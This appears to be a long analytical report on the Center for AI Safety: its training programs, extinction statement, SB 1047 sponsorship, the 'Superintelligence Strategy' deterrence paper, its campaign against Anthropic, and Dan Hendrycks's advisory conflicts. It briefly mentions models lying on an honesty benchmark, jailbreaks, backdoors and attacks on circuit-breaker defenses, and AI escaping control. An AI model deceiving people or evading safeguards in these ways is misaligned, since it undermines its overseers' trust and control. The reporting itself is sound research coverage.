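ML Safety Scholars cost $330,000, so it would roughly match the same yardstick if about six of its 63 graduates became safety researchers who otherwise would not have. That rate, about one in ten, seems achievable because many of the participants were already taking steps toward such a career, but they are also the people most likely to have become safety researchers without CAIS. The modelers recommended testing a program's effect by comparing participants' research before and after it with that of similar people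 who didn't take part. CAIS turned away about 350 applicants in 2022, and the strongest of them would make a fairly good comparison group.

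## How does its research relate to its politics?

On May 30, 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures had signed it. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence. CAIS explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Hendrycks's reason, given in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, was that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

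The sentence was also easy to sign because it asked for no pause and named no law. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. All three, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed the CAIS statement. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, but Meta's leaders did not. Pranksters had put false names on the earlier letter. CAIS confirmed the signatures on its own statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

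Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before his government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Quoting it let politicians mention human extinction in a speech and still be taken seriously. But the statement wasn't the only reason for governments' interest, because Sunak had met the heads of the three companies several days before it came out.

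The statement contains no research. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 50%, and they didn't have to explain how extinction would happen. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but not of how large the risk is.

### Did the warning crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed *Stop Talking about Tomorrow's AI Doomsday When AI Poses Risks Today*. Its editors worried that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. Hendrycks had tried to prevent this criticism in the press release, where he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and said that governments should confront future risks "as we grapple with" the immediate ones.

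Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the objection in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned people more in any case.

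This is a fairly strong answer on public opinion, but it doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, where a committee has time for only a few bills. The first large bill that CAIS's lobbying body sponsored was about catastrophes and did little about bias or misinformation, so the critics have a point about priorities even if they were wrong about the public's attention.

### The Action Fund and California's SB 1047

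The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying body, is legally separate from the charity, though Hendrycks has led both. The charity can measure how much a model knows about viruses and brief legislators on the result, which the Action Fund can then cite when asking for a vote. When two such bodies share staff or offices, each has to pay its share of the cost. Otherwise, tax-deductible gifts would fund more lobbying than the charity is allowed to do.

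In 2024 the Action Fund helped organize a letter in which more than 80 organizations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which then housed the US AI Safety Institute. The industry could easily accept that request, but it was much harder for it to accept SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

In Sacramento a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that helps to shape it and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three: the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organization Encode Justice. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The two thresholds are close to each other. An H100, the standard chip of the time, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so

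10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. CAIS's cluster of 256 older chips would have taken roughly a century. The bill also covered some modified versions of these models, if modifying them cost more than $10 million.

A developer of a covered model would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection. The attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost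 of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed the bill. Many opponents thought that developers of open-weight models would be held responsible for what other people did with those models. Some also pointed to Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan AI, which sells AI safety services. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Elon Musk backed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told the governor in August that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

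The split showed how little the 2023 statement had committed its signatories to. Altman and Hassabis had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but a year later their companies opposed the most prominent bill that tried to act on it. They could argue that regulation should be left to the federal government without contradicting the statement.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might make the public wrongly feel safe.

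CAIS's research bears on that argument. Ren and colleagues found in "Safetywashing" that scores on many tests rise with the amount of computing used in training, and that more capable models knew more hazardous biology. Training compute is therefore a reasonable initial guide to which general-purpose models need inspection, but a poor guide to which specialized ones do. Newsom's objection still applies to a model trained only on, say, protein sequences.

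A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. The Action Fund did not sponsor it, but the defeat of SB 1047 had made it much clearer what an acceptable bill would look like.

### Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025 Hendrycks turned from state law to relations between great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they focus on the point at which AI systems might do AI research themselves, each generation building the next. They argue that a country that reached this point first could dominate every other country, or could lose control of the system. Either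 outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they have good reason to stop it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a kind of deterrence already exists, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance should expect sabotage. Rivals would start by spying, then interfere covertly through insiders or hackers, then openly attack power supplies and data centers, and might eventually bomb them. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make this threat more stable by stating clearly what would trigger it and building data centers far from cities. They also recommend keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

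The main objection is that nobody can see the trigger. A missile launch shows up on radar, whereas an AI project might cross the critical line inside an ordinary-looking data center. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that a rival's project will succeed in dominating it, *q* the chance that sabotage would stop the project, *L* the loss if nobody stops it and *C* the cost of the retaliation that sabotage would bring. The government gains by attacking if

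*p* · *q* · *L* > *C*

With invented values of 100 for *L*, 20 for *C* and 0.5 for *q*, the government attacks whenever *p* is above 0.4. It could start a war over a harmless project if its intelligence agency puts *p* at 0.5 when the truth is 0.2, and if the agency makes the opposite mistake, it does nothing until it is too late. If the rival buries or spreads out its data centers so that *q* falls to 0.1, the government won't attack even when it is certain of the danger, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

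Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of CAIS replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), an essay in CAIS's magazine. Much of their defense is that deterrence is better than the alternatives. That is reasonable, since states would probably consider sabotage whether or not anyone published a theory of it. But the theory predicts stability only if governments can watch each other's laboratories far better than they do now.

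Little of the strategy depends on CAIS's experiments. A paper on representation engineering or jailbreaks is not evidence of whether China would bomb a data center in Texas. The research mattered mostly because it gave Hendrycks the standing to write with a former head of Google, and because the strategy needs reliable safeguards for powerful models, which CAIS works on.

### The essay on utilitarianism

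By the autumn of 2026, Hendrycks was criticizing the beliefs of people inside the companies. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) contends that some of them are utilitarians who imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems can have wellbeing and people can copy them cheaply, their total wellbeing could far exceed humanity's. Suppose that a future with ten billion happy people has a value of 10 and one with a trillion equally happy AIs has a value of 1,000. A strict utilitarian would give up the first future for a 10% chance of the second and a 90% chance of nothing, because the average value of that gamble is 100, ten times as high.

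Whether this endangers anyone depends on how many people with influence over AI companies reason this way and act on it. Money and rivalry would be enough to make the companies race even without such reasoning, and a company full of utilitarians might equally decide that extinction is the worst outcome, since it could destroy the whole future. Calling a moral theory's conclusion horrifying is also a weak refutation of the theory, since slave owners would have disliked what impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing implied about slavery.

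*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, called the essay well-informed and told readers that they needed to be ready to answer it, though many effective altruists have utilitarian sympathies and might have been expected to resent it.

The essay is in tension with research CAIS published in April of the same year, which measured "functional wellbeing" in AI models and created inputs that the models preferred to almost anything else. That research would be useful to anyone who wanted to fill the universe with blissful AIs. The essay fits much better with eigenism, a theory CAIS researchers were developing that bases concern for others on shared history instead of impartial sums. AI Frontiers lists eigenism among the essay's subjects. The theory supports CAIS's advocacy directly, without relying on measurements.

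The essay appeared on September 9, the same day that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that his post went viral and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of the leading companies drew more attention to the subject.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS aimed its next campaign at Anthropic and timed it for the company's stock market debut. *The MisAnthropic Statement* went online on November 18, 2026, the day before the shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, "yet races to build it first", and uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They urge people to reject what they call a reckless attempt to gain power for the greater good.

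CAIS's press release mentioned only joining the coalition, but both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also names CAIS as the organizer and sets out the three charges CAIS made in support.

**Self-improving AI.** CAIS accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The two are compatible if one believes, as Anthropic's leaders have often argued, that someone will build such systems anyway and that it had better be a careful company. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, disputes that defense in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026). He argues that a company that takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the conditions that supposedly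 force it to race. He also complains that Amodei avoided a television interviewer's direct question about whether AI could kill everyone. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, so he isn't neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on his credentials.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow development or strengthen safeguards. Futurism, which thought the change flagrantly contradicted the company's purpose, reported that Anthropic's reasons included an "anti-regulatory political climate". CAIS had been more understanding. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which a developer that holds back may fall behind without reducing the overall risk much, while one that loosens its commitments speeds up the race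 and gives the others a reason to do the same. This is the collective action problem from Hendrycks's textbook, where the remedy was to change the rules for everyone. A campaign against one company could push it to keep its promises, but would leave the others' incentives unchanged.

CAIS also said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The latest dispute concerned a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas in legislative form, and that the draft left out some things it would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) found this unconvincing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. In another post that month, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,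 Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's broader record is mixed. It asked for a weaker SB 1047, then spoke in favor of the amended version, and later endorsed SB 53.

Anthropic had defended itself in September, after Coxon resigned. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

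Amodei went further on November 30, announcing that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and denying that any incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay twelve days after CAIS's campaign began. That timing doesn't show that the campaign worked, because the training had been due to start in November and Anthropic may have made the decision earlier. But the delay was more than branding, because Anthropic gave up significant time in a close race.

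Much of the confusion comes from the word "safe", because Anthropic could be safer than its competitors and still not safe enough. Mowshowitz's view is close to this. He credits the company with costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. The signatories concede that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but don't compare Anthropic with them. Their statement is therefore much better evidence that Anthropic falls short of its own standards than that a customer would be safer with another company's model.

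### Who signed, and what it achieved

The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. They also included people who normally oppose each other over AI, such as Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Hendrycks said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

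The coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction, but it is less informative than it looks because Verdon and Tegmark can't want the same thing to happen next. Some signatories also had business reasons to dislike Anthropic. Thomas Wolf cofounded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin cofounded xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic.

The 90 or so names listed on the website are also weaker in one respect than those of 2023, because they do not include Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who gave the earlier statement much of its scientific authority. A Fields medallist is exceptionally intelligent but need not have any special knowledge of how Anthropic runs its laboratory.

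Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They also report that Anthropic raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest stock market debut ever, so the campaign evidently didn't deter investors much. It may have more effect on employees or legislators, but any such effect would take longer to appear.

### The call for a pause

On the day the statement was published, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He told the DealBook audience that the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. Constantin reports that under Hendrycks's plan, companies could keep selling access to their existing models while they made them more reliable, closed jailbreaks and backdoors, and helped to patch critical infrastructure. These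 tasks nearly match the 2021 problem list, so the pause would shift the whole industry toward the kind of work CAIS already does.

It was also a reversal, because *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks coauthored, had considered a voluntary moratorium and rejected it. The paper argued that armed forces want the very capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without a way to check for secret work, each side would suspect the other and carry on. Hendrycks explained at DealBook that the companies had blocked narrower rules for years. That is a good reason to give up on narrow rules, but it doesn't answer his earlier objection about verification.

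Max Hodak, who cofounded the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the same point on that panel, saying that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Felix Choussat disagrees in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, another essay in AI Frontiers, and proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

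Choussat's plan is plausible at first because the largest runs need enormous data centers that only a few companies own, so Hodak is wrong about the first year of a pause. But Hodak may be right about the tenth, because the plan would get harder to carry out over time. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and inspectors would have to watch ten times as many smaller projects or let the limit become less effective. A pause would probably slow this trend, since researchers use large amounts of computing to find better methods, but it wouldn't stop it.

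### Does the research lead the advocacy, or follow it?

CAIS says that its research comes first and gives its advocates facts and standing. The 2025 virology test is a clear example. When it came out, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* in AI Frontiers, using the scores to warn that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop. The scores were real and the warning was reasonable at the time, but it went beyond the data because the test measured whether models could answer questions, not what people could do with the answers. A later laboratory trial with novices found no clear overall benefit from language models, though it was too small to refute the warning.

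The center similarly presented the Remote Labor Index beside an estimate of lost wages, although an agent's success on self-contained projects can't by itself show that anyone's pay has fallen.

It is harder to show that politics decides what CAIS studies, though two projects suggest it may. The paper on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, opens by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which named biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and the benchmark covers the same three fields. CAIS researchers released TAR, the tamper-resistance method, in August 2024, while opponents of SB 1047 were arguing that nobody could be responsible for open-weight models once strangers had retrained them. A defense that survived retraining would have weakened that argument.

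The dates count against a simple version of this theory. In 2021, before CAIS or either of these political disputes existed, Hendrycks and his coauthors had proposed making models forget dangerous capabilities. CAIS's 2026 paper on political bias came after President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in government, but its researchers had already reported in February 2025 that models lean left. Politics plausibly affected how the research was framed, and perhaps which of several existing ideas got money and staff first.

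The MisAnthropic campaign fits neither account well, because it made almost no use of CAIS's measurements. Its complaint about "safety branding" resembles the argument of "Safetywashing", but that paper tested benchmarks, not companies. CAIS could have mentioned a result more favorable to Anthropic, whose model lied least in the first results of CAIS's MASK honesty test, while an xAI model lied most. Those models are long out of date, and a truthful chatbot doesn't make its developer's plans safe. Still, when a research organization tells the public that a company is not safe, people might expect it to report how that company's models did on the organization's own safety tests.

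The charity that publishes the benchmarks also ran the campaign against Anthropic, whose models it ranks, so the legal division between the two bodies doesn't separate its research from this campaign. The charity could run the campaign without using its lobbying allowance because the statement names a company but no bill.

This hardly matters for some tests. Most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, and independent testers run it themselves, so they would notice if CAIS reported unfair scores. It matters more for the Remote Labor Index, because nearly all of its projects are private and people whom CAIS recruits decide which work passes. Anthropic's Fable 5 got the best published score in 2026, which is some evidence of fair treatment, but that was months before the campaign. CAIS could have an outside group regrade a sample of the private projects without telling it which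 company's agent did the work.

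## Do its director's commercial ties create a conflict of interest?

Dan Hendrycks stopped advising AI companies on November 18, 2026, the day CAIS publicly said that Anthropic was not a safe company. He had advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on safety since 2023, and had also advised Scale AI, CAIS's partner on several benchmarks, since 2024. In 2024 he promoted a California AI safety bill while he owned part of Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI models.

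People have a conflict of interest when others rely on their impartial judgment and they have a private reason to prefer one answer. The term describes a person's position, so someone can have a conflict and still behave perfectly. How serious the conflict is depends on what the person stood to gain, whether the people relying on them knew, whether they stepped aside from decisions that affected the gain, and whether the conflict changed their work. The effect on the work matters most but is hard to observe, so institutions mostly make rules about the other three.

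### What he held and what it paid

| Company | Role | Dates | Pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Safety adviser | July 2023 to November 2026 | $1 a year | None |
| Gray Swan AI | Cofounder and adviser | Public launch in July 2024 | None after July 2024 | A stake of unknown size until July 2024 |
| Scale AI | Adviser | November 2024 to November 2026 | $12 a year | None |

The salary figures come from Hendrycks himself. He told TIME in 2023 that he took $1 a year and no equity from xAI to avoid conflicts of interest, and SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography from a Singapore AI conference, gives the same terms. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quotes him saying that Scale paid "12x my xAI role". By those figures, he earned less than $30 in total from the two posts.

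Equity would create a much greater conflict of interest than a token salary, because an adviser who owned xAI shares would profit whenever investors thought better of xAI, and perhaps whenever they thought worse of a competitor. Hendrycks says he turned down $20 million in xAI equity, according to a 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Advisory posts also bring access and influence, which are harder to value. Goldman noted that Scale was gaining an adviser with connections throughout the industry, including to Musk, who had just helped Donald Trump win the presidency.

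A role at Meta is harder to establish. Constantin reports that Michael Barbaro, who moderated the DealBook panel, said Hendrycks had advised "several" AI companies until hours earlier. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue* lists him among its subjects. That suggests some involvement, but doesn't show that he had a formal post or what it paid. In March 2026 his homepage, which Longterm Wiki copied, mentioned only xAI and Scale.

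Those two posts were easy to find. The homepage mentions both, as do MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, his mentor biography for a research training program, and Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile by one of his funders. CAIS's press page links to the Verge story in which Peters and Roth (2023) reported the xAI appointment. His stake in Gray Swan was much less visible while it mattered.

### The Gray Swan dispute

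On July 2, 2024, Hendrycks testified to a committee of the California legislature in favor of SB 1047, the safety bill that the CAIS Action Fund was sponsoring. Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later. Its first products included Shade, a tool for testing AI models, and Cygnet, the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. The company listed Hendrycks on its website as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

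Brandon Gorrell of the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) made the accusation on July 19. He said the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". The bill would create demand for safety testing, and Hendrycks owned part of Gray Swan, a company that could supply it. Gray Swan might also gain power over the industry if its tests became the accepted standard. It already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government.

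The claim about who wrote the bill was the weakest part of the allegation. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that the sponsors gave technical advice but that Senator Scott Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Pirate Wires also had to correct its statement that a new state agency could designate the outside auditors. The bill did not give the agency that power, which it could have used to direct business to a favored company.

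Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were like an accounting firm's, and would check whether a developer had done what it claimed, not whether its tests were good enough. He said that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer such audits, and that as an adviser he wasn't involved in any such work. Gorrell pointed out that a developer would need test results before an auditor could check anything, and that a tool like Shade could produce them. This is a good answer, because Gray Swan could profit just as well by selling tests to the companies being audited as by auditing them.

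On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Gray Swan didn't say in the announcement what the stake was worth, or whether he would sell it or give it away, so it is unclear how much the decision cost him.

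Some of his defenders exaggerated the sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, first wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible because he had given away about $20 million in equity after "trolls" attacked him. It later explained in a footnote that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the figure referred to the xAI shares he says he refused. Calling the critics trolls was also unfair, since they had identified a real financial interest.

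The financial interest was probably modest. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, which few companies could afford to train. If ten developers had each bought a contract the size of the British one, the total would have been about £1.3 million. That would have helped a new company, but someone mainly interested in money would have made much more by accepting the xAI shares.

Hendrycks looks worst on disclosure. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly when he testified, so legislators would have struggled to learn about his stake unless he told them. He gave it up before the legislature's final votes in August, but after the Action Fund had helped draft the bill. He could have avoided the dispute by divesting before he spoke for the bill.

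But Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan doesn't seem to have affected his position. Gorrell identifies no clause that the Action Fund shaped to suit the company, and the Action Fund kept campaigning for the bill after Hendrycks agreed to divest. He had also been arguing for better safety tests since 2021, and that belief would explain both why he supported the bill and why he helped start the company.

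The 2024 paper on circuit breakers created a more direct conflict. Hendrycks co-wrote it, and it reported that Gray Swan's Cygnet resisted nearly every attack. Gray Swan could use that result to sell its product, and several of the people who measured it had founded the company. The paper also tested open-weight models, which outsiders could attack for themselves and soon did, so the research did not depend on Cygnet alone.

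### Did xAI listen to its safety adviser?

Before Hendrycks joined xAI, CAIS had warned in its newsletter that a new Musk company would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee, to ask how xAI would approach safety, and this led to his advisory role. He told TIME that the warning still stood, but he expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading company regardless, and he wanted to help make its systems as safe as possible. Anthropic's leaders give much the same reason for building dangerous technology, though an adviser adds far less to the competition than a developer does.

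The best evidence that xAI listened to CAIS's director is the company's promise to limit how often its models lie on MASK, CAIS's honesty test. xAI probably would not have chosen that test without him. But the limit was generous, and xAI's draft policy had listed circuit breakers only as a possibility.

xAI also supported SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. But Musk had been warning about AI for years, and Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, noted that he had given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which also backed the bill. Musk may well have supported it without any advice.

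Hendrycks's influence on xAI's products had obvious limits. In July 2025, two years after he became an adviser to the company, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X. An outside adviser can recommend tests but usually can't delay a release. Musk's statements are little help in judging what the advice achieved. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that in September 2026 Musk called the danger of AI "very significant", but he had said similar things long before he hired Hendrycks.

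xAI could also have influenced CAIS, though the published scores show little sign of it. Grok 2 had the worst score in the first MASK results. In the 2026 test of political consistency, one version of Grok did better than the leading models from OpenAI and Google, and a newer version did worse.

An influence on the choice of topics would be harder to detect. Musk has long complained that rival chatbots are too left-wing, and CAIS has published two papers that found political bias in language models. But Hendrycks was testing models' moral judgments in 2020, three years before xAI existed, so the subject fits his own interests as well as Musk's.

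### Scale AI's part in the benchmarks

CAIS works much more closely with Scale than with xAI. CAIS and Scale had already released WMDP and begun collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam when Hendrycks became Scale's adviser, and he said at the time that they had been doing research together for a year. The advisory role therefore can't have caused the collaboration and looks more like a result of it.

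Scale sells evaluations to AI developers, so having the whole industry quote one of these tests is good advertising. It may also be selling training data to the companies whose models the benchmark ranks. If Scale knows the private questions, it could supply a customer with similar material, deliberately or by accident, and raise that customer's score. CAIS gets help with projects that would be difficult for a small charity to manage alone. Hendrycks's $12 a year adds almost nothing to these interests. The conflict comes from the relationship between the two organizations, so his resignation as an adviser doesn't end it.

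The conflict of interest became more serious in June 2025. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI development at Meta, as Meta's *Alexandr Wang* records, and Meta bought nearly half of Scale. That made an AI developer a major owner of a company that helped make AI tests. The Remote Labor Index, whose projects are nearly all private, came out four months later.

There is no good evidence that Scale has distorted a result, and Anthropic's top score on the Remote Labor Index counts against the idea. But a leak of private questions would be hard to spot. One way to look for it is to check whether the models of Scale's customers do unusually well on the private questions compared with the public ones.

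Wang was still running Scale when he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. Scale had contracts with the US military, so Wang had a business reason to want governments to treat AI as a matter of national security. Readers could easily find this out, because his name was on the paper and his job was well known. The paper's main idea, that states will sabotage each other's AI projects, also does little to help Scale sell its services.

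Schmidt's connection involves more money. Hendrycks has been a fellow of Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program since 2023, with a project on representation engineering, and Schmidt Sciences also provided the $250,000 in prizes for CAIS's SafeBench contest. This funding is philanthropic, not commercial, but a researcher has far more reason to please a major funder than to please a company that pays $12 a year. These links are public too, and they don't show that Schmidt influenced the paper's argument.

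### Leaving on the day of the campaign

Hours after he stopped advising AI companies, Hendrycks accused Anthropic on the DealBook panel of having no safety plan. The timing suggests he resigned because he couldn't credibly attack one company, or ask for a pause on all of them, while advising its competitors. He may also have been frustrated with the companies for blocking narrower rules.

Hendrycks was right to resign, but he did it too late to avoid the conflict. CAIS led the MisAnthropic Statement, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Collecting dozens of prominent signatures takes more than a few hours, so much of the preparation must have taken place while Hendrycks was still advising one of Anthropic's direct competitors. US federal ethics rules, which don't apply to charities, treat an official's former consulting client as a possible source of bias for a year after the work ends. By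 that standard, he would have had to resign in 2025 or let someone else run the campaign.

Disclosure was uneven. Barbaro told the DealBook audience about the advisory work. The website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* identifies Hendrycks only as executive director of CAIS, although it gives past affiliations for several other signatories, describing Babuschkin as a cofounder of xAI and another signatory as a former OpenAI researcher. A sentence about Hendrycks's other roles would have let readers decide whether those roles mattered.

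He stood to gain little. He held no xAI shares, and the pause he called for that day would have hurt xAI, which needs large training runs to catch up with the leading companies. The campaign also had a reason unrelated to xAI for singling out Anthropic. The campaign's website says Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", which makes it the natural target for a complaint about safety branding. Many signatories, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, had their own reputations to protect and no obvious reason to help Musk.

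But a company that promises less may be no safer, and xAI benefits if only its competitor has to answer for its safety record. CAIS can address the suspicion of favoritism by holding Hendrycks's former clients to the same standard. It could easily start with xAI's promise about lying, because CAIS wrote the test and can check whether each new version of Grok passes it.

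## How did a small nonprofit gain so much influence?

CAIS spent about $7.2 million in 2024, according to Impala. Anthropic raised over $81 billion in its stock market debut two years later. Yet the largest AI companies report their scores on a CAIS exam when they release a model, and a British prime minister quoted CAIS's warning about extinction.

### Money and staff

CAIS had five employees in 2022 and took in $6.66 million but spent only $817,000, according to Cause IQ's record of its first tax filing. Time reported that it had more than a dozen employees in 2023. Its revenue reached $10.2 million in 2024.

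CAIS's 2024 budget could have paid for roughly 22 people at most. This assumes that the compute cluster cost about $2.8 million, as it apparently had in 2023, leaving $4.4 million for everything else. It also assumes that each person cost $200,000, including taxes and benefits, and that CAIS spent nothing on rent, travel or prizes. The $200,000 guess is reasonable because three research engineers in the 2024 filing earned between $144,000 and $192,000, according to Lucido, a database of nonprofit pay. The executive director earned $321,000. The highest salary a year earlier was $221,000.

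METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is slightly larger. It took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. CAIS is therefore not unusually rich or poor for its field, and its budget doesn't explain much of its influence.

Most of CAIS's early money came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which awarded it four grants in less than a year. These grants are listed in the records of Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The other figures below come from Grantable (which compiles grants from tax filings), Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*, and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

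| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | 2022 | $6.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 to October 2023 | $12.5 million |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023–2024 | $2.5 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype | 2024 | $1 million |
| Georgetown University | 2024 | $361,000 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit parent | 2024 | $333,000 |

Schmidt Sciences has also paid for particular projects, such as the SafeBench prizes.

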